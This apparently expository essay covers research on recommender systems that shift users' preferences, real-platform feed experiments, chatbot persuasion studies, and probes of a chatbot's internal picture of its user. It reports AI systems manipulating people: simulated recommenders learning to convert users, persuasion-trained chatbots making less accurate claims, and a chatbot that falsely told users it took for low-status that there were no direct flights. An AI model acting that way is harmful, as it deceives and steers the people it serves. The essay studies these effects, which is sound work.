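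These figures use the simulated users' real tastes. Measurements based only on the learned model were less reliable. The model's estimate of the value of the unpenalised long-run recommender's videos, judged by natural tastes, was 2.05, when the real figure was −1.09, so most of the problem did not show up. The model's estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, and a recommender trained entirely on the learned model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users.

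The fixed choice rule is the crucial assumption. Carroll and colleagues argue that an assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because different tastes can lead to the same choices and nobody observes the tastes. When they gave the network a somewhat incorrect rule, its estimates remained fairly good. A worse rule also made its forecasts of choices worse, so a company could compare several rules and keep the one that forecasts best. But that comparison can't detect a wrong rule that forecasts equally well, such as one that counts a compulsive habit as a taste.

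A system can steer people without its designers having a theory of what those people want. A company could train a long-run recommender on clicks alone, and the recommender would only need to predict how today's suggestions affect next month's clicks. It might track something like the user's tastes to do this, but no one would have to identify those tastes or explain how they lead to choices. The company would need a theory of what people want only to tell whether the recommender had changed those wants, so without one it could be very good at changing its users and have no way of knowing it.

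### Which preferences should count?

Even if the company could perfectly measure everyone's preferences, including how they would change, it would still have to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that assigns a value to each step. The extended version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can have different values depending on the person's state of mind. The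 system's actions can change θ as well as the outside situation.

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, and values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values further showings at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state of mind.

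A system might maximise the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his views at the time. If it shows him conspiracies at every step, he rates the first showing −100 and, once converted, each later one 100, so the running totals are −100, 0 and 100. If it leaves him alone, the totals are 10, 20 and 30. Leaving him alone scores higher over one or two steps, but converting him scores higher over three or more. The table shows how the three-step totals depend on whose judgement counts.

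| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If Bob judges each step as it happens, the original Bob's objection counts only once, and enough later approvals can outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement implicitly use this method. Even if Bob rated the first showing at −1,000, converting him would give a higher total rating from the thirteenth step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind, a permanent change and no randomness. If the system can get a higher average rating after the change than it ever could before it, then over a long enough period every best strategy involves changing the person.

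Counting only Bob's final preferences is worse, because his original preferences then don't count. Even with a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. People often see more clearly in hindsight, which is a good reason to trust a final judgement, but not when the system being judged has helped to form it.

Serving Bob's initial preferences gives the result most people would want here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he had started out as a believer, the system would keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would convert him back against his wishes at the time. A system that serves someone's initial preferences may also still change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant serving that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after it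 detects that he hates it.

Changing the length of the planning period doesn't reliably solve the problem. A short period discourages slow persuasion because it leaves less time for results. But it also hides delayed harms, such as users trusting a service less after clicking on its clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

A defender of moment-by-moment ratings could say that the numbers are wrong because the original Bob should object more strongly if a lifetime of conspiracies is at stake. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his ratings too, and the two would escalate forever. Adding up their ratings also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them, and it is unclear how anyone could check this.

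Their strongest argument applies the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She values a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would think the nudge is good for her, or at least not nearly as bad as converting Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only these numbers can recommend the nudge for Diana and not the conspiracies for Bob. Even complete knowledge of what a person wants in every state of mind therefore doesn't determine what would be good for them, just as complete knowledge of behaviour didn't determine a person's wants in Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

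Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and each one either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. Their most cautious proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. That protects Bob, but it stops the trainer from nudging Diana at all. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences are changing.

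### How large are the effects on real platforms?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. The best evidence since then concerns political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either the feed that X's algorithm ranks or the one that shows the latest posts first, and paid them to use it. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, and the 4,965 people who completed it did so after about seven weeks on average.

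About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study. Those who switched away from it showed no significant change in their political attitudes. But compared with people who stayed on the latest-first feed, those who switched from it to the algorithmic feed used X more (0.14 standard deviations) and moved towards conservative views on policy and current events (0.12). If views follow a bell curve, the shift in views would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

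The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported, how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other, or how satisfied they were with their lives. In a University of St.Gallen article, the researchers suggest that opinions about current issues may shift faster than political identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The finding depends on the approximately 1,200 participants who had been using the latest-first feed, far fewer than the study's total. They had chosen that feed over the default, so they may differ from most users. Conservatives and independents also moved further to the right than liberals did, as Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

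Earlier studies had mostly found no political effects. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the latest posts first. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to content they already agree with.

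Gauthier and colleagues think the Meta result and theirs are compatible, since they too found no effect from turning the algorithm off. They suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which people keep following after it is turned off. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. If that is right, a test that turns off an algorithm after years of use will miss much of what it has done. But the platforms also differ, and no one has tested turning the algorithm on for new Facebook users.

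Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain, considers the shift in people's opinions a by-product of X's algorithm showing them engaging political posts, which in that period happened to be conservative. If he is right, the algorithm steered people's opinions without modelling those opinions as something to change. The evidence does not show that it changed opinions because doing so increased engagement.

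An experiment on a large short-video platform shows that a system can also steer people against its operators' intentions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Among a randomly chosen group of users, late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

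Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign corrected a mistake in the algorithm's estimates of users' preferences. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and had shown them so few that it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them more. People watched, the system updated its estimates, and it went on recommending similar videos after the reminders stopped. This was a correction for the purpose of predicting clicks, but the system learned that these users would watch celebrities at three in the morning and had no way to process the message that they should be asleep.

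The X study found changes in people's opinions and in which accounts they followed. Like a habit, the new follows continue until someone undoes them. The sleep campaign changed how long people spent watching and what the platform offered them. Both results could have occurred without any change in people's underlying wants. A woman who watches more celebrity videos because her feed contains more of them may have the same tastes as before. To test whether tastes changed, researchers could offer the same selection of videos to people who had been through the campaign and people who hadn't, then compare their choices, although a difference could still come from habit.

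Someone's ranking of political priorities is closer to a want, and that did shift on X. But a person may rank crime higher because she now believes there is more of it, while caring no more about safety. Field studies therefore have not clearly shown the large preference shifts found in the simulations. They do show that an algorithm can slightly change people's opinions and routines within weeks, and that some of the effect can persist after its cause is gone.

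### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can tailor its arguments to what it knows about the person it is talking to. If steering people depended on a detailed model of the individual, this tailoring should make its arguments much more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tests this in three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues.

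Tailoring increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Other methods mattered more. Additional training for persuasion made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the chatbots to use more facts and evidence, but they also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate.

This resembles the space-bar task, where the steering network had no information about the individual and relied on errors that most people make. A persuasive chatbot may still depend on knowledge of what people want, though. Its training text contains an enormous amount about what people care about and which arguments move them, and it can use this before it has any information about the person it is talking to. Tailoring might also help more when a chatbot has access to months of someone's private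 conversations than when it has only a few facts about them.

The experiments measured people's political opinions, which can change while their aims stay the same. A tenant who wants lower rent might come to support a housing policy because a chatbot gave her a false figure about its effects. She would still want lower rent, and the chatbot would have made her less likely to get it.

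## When does good prediction require a model of a person's aims?

The steering experiments worked because the people in them responded much as earlier participants had. Forecasting is harder when circumstances change.

Suppose a woman drives to her job at a hospital every weekday. On 190 of the last 200 mornings she crossed the bridge, which takes 20 minutes. On the other ten she took the coast road, which takes 45. One program, a route log, stores these counts and gives a 95% chance that she will cross the bridge tomorrow. Another, a route planner, stores a map, her destination and a note that she visits her mother on the coast road about one morning in twenty. It also gives a 95% chance that she will cross the bridge, so we couldn't tell which program is better from another year of ordinary mornings.

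Then the bridge closes for repairs. The coast road is the only other route in the log, so the forecast based on the log now gives it 100%. The planner finds a 28-minute valley road that she has never driven and gives it 95%. She will probably take it. But if she has never heard of the valley road, the planner will be wrong, so a forecaster needs to know something about her beliefs as well as her aims.

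Transport researchers disagree about whether they need models of travellers' aims. In *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?*, Hawkins and Armantalab (2026) describe a committee chair who predicted that AI trained on large amounts of data would make traditional models of travel behaviour obsolete. They reply that equally accurate models can make different assumptions about people's motives, and so predict different responses to a new policy. For example, one commuter may drive because the bus is slow, and another because her neighbours look down on bus passengers. They make the same trips today, but a new lane that made the bus faster would tempt only the first to switch. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

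### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in 1976, when governments were using large statistical models to choose economic policies. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower in years with higher inflation. The models treated this as a lasting trade-off, which implied that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster.

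Lucas assumed that the equations in an econometric model summarise the rules people use to make decisions, such as how big a pay rise to ask for. He also assumed that people choose these rules to get what they want in the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes those circumstances, and so changes which rules serve people best. Equations fitted under the old policy will therefore tend to fail under the new one. To forecast a new policy's effects, an economist must work out people's new rules from a model of what they want and what options they have.

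Suppose prices have risen by 2% a year for a long time, and workers settle for pay rises of 2%. If prices unexpectedly rise by 5%, labour becomes cheap compared with the goods it produces, and firms hire more people. The data then show that 3 extra points of inflation reduce unemployment. But if the government makes 5% inflation its policy, workers will ask for 5% pay rises, labour will cost as much relative to goods as before, and the extra jobs will disappear. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, which fits this argument, although Keynesian economists thought this mostly had other causes.

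Lucas's argument requires a model of whatever drives people's choices, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. A finance ministry could use either of Gruber and Köszegi's models to forecast cigarette sales after a tax rise, although smokers abandon their own plans to quit in only one of them. Lucas's solution also assumes that a new policy doesn't change what people want. The simulated recommenders that shifted their users' tastes would violate that assumption.

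One reply to Lucas is that a forecaster can learn from many past changes instead of relying on a theory. Given records of 500 road closures, a purely statistical program might find that drivers who lose their usual road mostly take the quickest remaining route to where they usually park. It would then forecast traffic on the valley road correctly, even though nobody had specified what commuters want. Online platforms get this kind of evidence from routine tests.

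This works only for the kinds of change that are in the records. Data on road closures won't show what drivers do when the hospital starts letting staff work from home. The program's rule also uses the woman's usual parking place as the planner uses her destination. So varied evidence may remove the need for designers to supply a theory of her aims, but only because the program has learned part of that theory from the data.

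### Predicting people from physics alone

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent. Someone who takes this stance works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett then imagines Martians who would need no concept of aims, because they could predict people by calculating the physics of their bodies and surroundings.

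In one of his examples, a Martian and a human watch a woman answer the phone. Her husband says he'll be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

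Dennett argues that the Martian is missing something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for shares, he could dial with a different finger or use different words without changing the effect on the market. The Martian can calculate the result of each version, but has no concept of "ordering shares" that covers them all.

Dennett stipulates that the Martian predicts everything perfectly, so the argument can't show that prediction always requires a grasp of people's aims. A critic could also argue that "ordering shares" is just a convenient label for creatures who can't do the physics. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replies that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail, whether or not anyone uses that description.

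This gives predictors with limited memory a reason to represent aims. If 20 roads can each be open or closed, a log of the woman's choice in every combination would need over a million entries, while the planner needs only a map, travel times and a few facts about where she is going. But a short description of behaviour may not be a true account of what someone wants. Dennett accepted that two different interpretations of a person could predict equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. The contented and contrary smokers are an extreme case.

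### Reading minds or reading behaviour

It can be hard to tell whether a successful predictor represents what others want and believe or has only learned rules about their behaviour. Psychologists have argued for decades about which is true of chimpanzees. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. A barrier hid one piece of food from the dominant animal, and the low-ranking one tended to go for that piece. This suggests it understood what its rival could see.

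Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that the chimpanzee might be following a simpler rule, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal has faced. Even a chimpanzee that reads minds has to infer what its rival sees from how the rival behaves. It might reason that the rival faced the food, therefore saw it, and therefore will take it. A chimpanzee that skipped the step about seeing would make the same prediction from the same evidence, so more experiments of this kind can't settle the question.

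Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different test. A chimpanzee would try on two visors of different colours, one see-through and one opaque, and then choose which of two people wearing them to beg from. Since it would never have watched anyone else wear the visors, it would have no rule about how wearers behave, and could succeed only by applying its own experience to them. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues published a related experiment with great apes. Some apes had learned that a barrier was opaque, and others had learned that a similar-looking one was see-through. Both groups then watched a person behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. The apes who had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look towards where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. This is good evidence for mind-reading, though a sceptic could still argue that the apes were applying a rule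 about lines of sight without any concept of belief.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animation of a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he most wanted Mexican food, although there was no Mexican truck. A computer model that assumed the student was acting efficiently on his wants and beliefs gave the same answer, which a rule that people want whatever they walk towards would not. Across two experiments, the model closely matched people's judgements, and comparisons with simpler models, including one based only on movement, showed that each part of the model improved the match.

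These results are about how people interpret others, and don't show that the interpretations are correct. But they suggest that a good test has to use a situation in which the person's aim and usual behaviour lead to different predictions. For example, if a Mexican food truck comes to campus tomorrow, a forecaster that has inferred the student's favourite food will predict his choice better than one with only a record of where he has bought lunch.

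### What a capable system must contain

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result that bears directly on the reply to Lucas. Their agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Forecasting is a special case in which the decision is a forecast and the score is its accuracy. An intervention changes part of the situation, as when the bridge closes. Experimenters can also mix interventions with any probabilities.

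Suppose an agent is told which mixture applies and makes the best possible decision under every such mixture. According to the theorem, its decisions alone are almost always enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its score, including which things influence which and how strongly. If its decisions are slightly worse, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

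The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent is a program that forecasts whether the woman will cross the bridge, and she crosses on 95% of mornings when it is open. If the experimenters close the bridge with probability c, her chance of crossing is 0.95 × (1 − c), which falls below one half when c passes about 47%. If the program switches its forecast at that point, we can calculate the 95% from that value of c.

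The theorem requires demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable, and the best decision must depend on the situation. The decision must also not affect what determines its score. This last condition excludes forecasts that people react to, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could hold without it. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may contain only part of the causal model.

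Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. In their setting, a world model gives the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines every such probability P to within

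√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a video service's suggestion of a certain video makes a bored user absorbed 30% of the time. With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the service's policy determines this figure to within about 7 percentage points. With 1,001 steps, the margin is about 2 points.

To extract the figure, an experimenter has the system try the suggestion 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the suggestion works at most k times or that it works more than k times. The system's first action commits it to one of these. If the real chance is 30%, a competent system will switch from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 30. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a small simulated environment. It recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

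The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a policy that contains any information about these probabilities. A recommender that aims only for the next click could therefore work without a world model. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender of this kind still shifted its users' tastes.

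Two later papers extend the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't observe everything: Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). The extension matters for systems that deal with people, because no system can observe everything about its users. Nayebi also requires only good average performance. Under these conditions, a competent agent needs a memory that separates histories leading to clearly different observable futures. But it may be impossible to recover the hidden causes of the agent's observations from its behaviour, because different causes can produce the same observations.

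These theorems show that a system's policy contains certain information, but they do not show how the system uses it. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that their agents use the world model to plan. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that some agents succeed even when the part meant to model the world models it poorly. They tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some of those that learned from images earned high rewards although their internal forecasts were badly wrong after a few steps. When one such agent had to plan using only its internal model, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. This is compatible with the theorems, since the agent may store the missing information elsewhere or know too little to pursue a wide range of goals.

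Even an accurate world model that a system uses for planning may contain nothing about what is good for people, because it only gives the probability of each response. Richens and colleagues deliberately leave rewards out of their description of the environment, so the only goals in their theorem are those the agent has to achieve. A user's own goals enter the model only through their effect on how she responds.

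### Predicting orbits without gravity

The theorems describe systems that can cope with many changes or pursue many goals, but developers usually train predictors on one task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a predictor learns about the causes of what it predicts. They used planets because the cause of their orbits is known. Kepler could predict orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the sun's and the planet's masses, which falls with the square of the distance between them.

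Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the correct values, but its estimates of the rest were poor. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best described its force estimates in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three ignored distance altogether. When the force estimates came instead from a simple method that was given the true positions, speeds and masses, the same search produced Newton's law every time.

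The task is hard partly because orbits don't contain all the information needed to work out the force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path round the sun, so no record of that path, however long, can reveal the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces in our solar system and, in the larger test, giving the network two correct force values from each orbit it had to complete. The network still failed to work out how the force changed with distance.

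Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. But when trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They also tended to treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. The networks had still learned a lot about the board. After some further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

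In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network was partly to blame. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal map of space was poor, which made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

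These networks learned different things depending on how much of the past they could use. With the last 100 positions, a network's internal activity contained almost exact information about the shape of the ellipse, but only rough information about the force. With just two positions, the opposite was true. So the networks could learn something close to Newton's account, but the network that had learned Kepler's made better predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. They read out the information about shape and force without altering it, so they haven't shown that the networks relied on it.

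When someone has a settled life and a long record of past behaviour, extrapolating from that record may predict their behaviour better than a rough guess at their aims. The guess may become more useful when they move house or lose their job.

### The limits of the pressure to represent interests

Limited memory and the need to forecast behaviour in many new situations strongly favour a predictor that represents the aims driving that behaviour. For example, the single fact that the woman is driving to the hospital explains what she does on every open road. But suppose the long drive is slowly damaging her back, and she would be better off in a job closer to home. She hasn't noticed the damage or thought of changing jobs, so neither affects her route. Representing them would not improve the score of a program that forecasts her route.

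None of the theorems would require a program that predicts a commuter's route to represent the damage that driving does to her back. Richens and Everitt's method reconstructs only what affects the agent's score, which for this program means her route and its causes. The damage is an effect of the drive, so the method would leave it out. Nayebi likewise points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. The program therefore need not distinguish two commuters with the same habits and different interests, just as a model that only predicts legal Othello moves need not distinguish two boards with the same legal moves.

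A forecaster has more reason to model a person's interests as they begin to affect behaviour. If the woman's back starts to hurt, she may stop more often on the way and later look for another job, so representing the pain would help a program forecast her movements years ahead. Knowing that the smoker wishes to quit is useful only to the extent that the wish changes what he does, such as how he responds to free patches or to his daughter. If he almost always gives in to the craving, the wish may change very little.

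## What do models trained on human text represent about people?

The fact that driving was hurting the commuter's back did not help the program forecast her route. It might help a language model, because the model's training text includes what physiotherapists write about long drives and what commuters write once the pain starts. People also write down their reasons for what they do and the advice they would give a friend.

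A letter to an advice column might read, "I promised my daughter on Sunday that I'd stop. On Monday I bought another packet, and afterwards I felt". A model that treats the purchase as a sign of what the writer wanted will favour "better" as the next word, while one that tracks the conflict between the promise and the purchase will favour "ashamed", which is probably the better prediction. Training on text therefore rewards a model for tracking what people want as well as what they do, including wants they never manage to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can show.

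Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since the letter-writer may be a contented smoker who expresses remorse because he thinks it will get his letter printed. To continue the letter well, a model needs to predict what remorseful people write, and its score doesn't depend on whether this writer is sincere.

### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They called the result Centaur. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and which key they pressed. The experiments cover about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. In a typical one, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to win points. The researchers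 trained the model to predict only the key presses, by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and also tried Centaur on experiments that differed from anything in its training. The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without retraining | Psychologists' own model |
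|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story (magic carpets for spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted behaviour better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. But the comparison put those models at a slight disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, and here they had to predict people they had not been fitted to.

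Predicting key presses well may also require very little understanding of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed, it still outperformed them on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice. But its forecasts were better with the real instructions in every comparison, so it was making some use of them.

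In another test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted people's actual choices, which Liu and Ding count as a failure to follow instructions. That seems the wrong way to judge a model meant to predict behaviour, because the transcript showed the participant pressing other keys too. Anyone predicting the participant's next choice should disregard an order the participant is plainly ignoring.

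A more damaging test is to let Centaur play by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this differs from forecasting. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. Someone who notices might change machines once in 100 rounds. The rule "she'll do what she did last time" then gets 98 of 99 forecasts right, but a player who follows it never changes machines at all. When Centaur made its own choices in this task, some runs stuck with the first machine throughout and others seemed to choose at random. Llama without the retraining forecast choices less well but adapted to the swap more convincingly. (The choices they had to forecast came from a simple learning algorithm, not from people.)

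Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on the test, predicted people's choices less accurately than a model designed for it. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more mistakes than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. In a slot-machine task where people have either one free choice or six, its average reward was 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues tested the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the task's main effect, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. These findings can both be right, since a simulated player can earn about as much as people do while making different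 choices. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's.

A separate complaint is that even perfect forecasts would explain nothing. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Binz accepted part of this when he told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. Either way, the slot machine experiments are a weak test of whether prediction requires a grasp of people's aims. Everyone in them was told what to aim for, so a forecaster had little to gain by working out what each person wanted.

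### Predicting one person

Predicting what a particular person will say about themselves is harder. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Given only facts such as someone's age and gender, the best model predicted their answer to a personality question 32% of the time. Given their answers to the other 49 questions, the best model was right 49% of the time. The weakest model was right 24% of the time in both cases. In economic games where choices ran from 0 to 100, the best forecasts of a player's next move were off by about 18 points on average, even with a record of the earlier rounds.

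The leading general-purpose models also made people too alike, with forecasts that had only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's real answers. Centaur's had 93%, and it ranked second of the 20 models at matching whole populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals. The two aims can conflict because a model with little information about someone does best by guessing near the middle, and a thousand such guesses make a population with hardly any unusual people. Huang and colleagues improved both by training two models on more varied data, but the gains were much larger for populations (46% to 63%) than for individuals (4% to 12%).

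*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant almost always makes its forecasts of people worse. The paper compared models that had only learned to continue text with further-trained versions of the same models, using data from about 208,000 participants. The loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step, but it has been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

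The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text picks up people's typical mistakes, and that training it to give correct answers then overwrites them. If so, the same training can make a model better at answering correctly and worse at predicting what people will say.

The same study tested whether describing the person first improves forecasts. The researchers put an imitation interview before each transcript, giving details such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). It didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. But Centaur forecast people 0.28 standard deviations better than its parent model on tasks from the new collection that were absent from its training, so further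 training can also help if its goal is to match people.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and used what each person said to build a simulation of them. An interview can include reasons and regrets that a list of demographic facts leaves out, so the failure of short descriptions is weak evidence against this method. But comparing a simulation's survey answers with the person's own would still only test how well it predicts what they say.

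### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A model's forecasts alone can't show what it represents. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open chatbot from Meta, for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They first read out these representations, then altered them.

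Each layer of the chatbot turns every piece of text in a conversation into a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. The researchers trained the weights on thousands of conversations in which language models had played users of a known type. They added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, to the end of each conversation and applied the probe to the numbers at that point.

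On conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the traits 94% to 98% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers, which suggests that the chatbot was combining clues and not just passing on individual words. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy with real people, because a language model playing a teenager may sound more like a teenager than a real one does. The added sentence also prompts the chatbot to work out the trait, so the result shows that the information was available on request, but not whether the chatbot had been using it beforehand.

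Chen and colleagues addressed that in the second step. They trained another set of probes on the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. They then pushed the chatbot's internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with, for example, high or low status, and had the chatbot answer 30 questions per trait under each setting. They asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user. It was right on 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

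One of the questions was about travelling to Hawaii. The chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when its estimate of the user's status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights. This is good evidence that the chatbot used that estimate, and that doing so gave the user worse information. Someone with little money might well want the cheaper connecting flight, but falsely believing that there are no direct flights doesn't help them.

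The probes that were best at reading the traits were less good at changing the answers, succeeding 80% to 93% of the time. So the direction in which a trait is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one that most affects the output. Even a successful change doesn't establish how the chatbot normally produces its answers, because a large enough change to its internal numbers might produce a stereotyped answer through a process it rarely uses.

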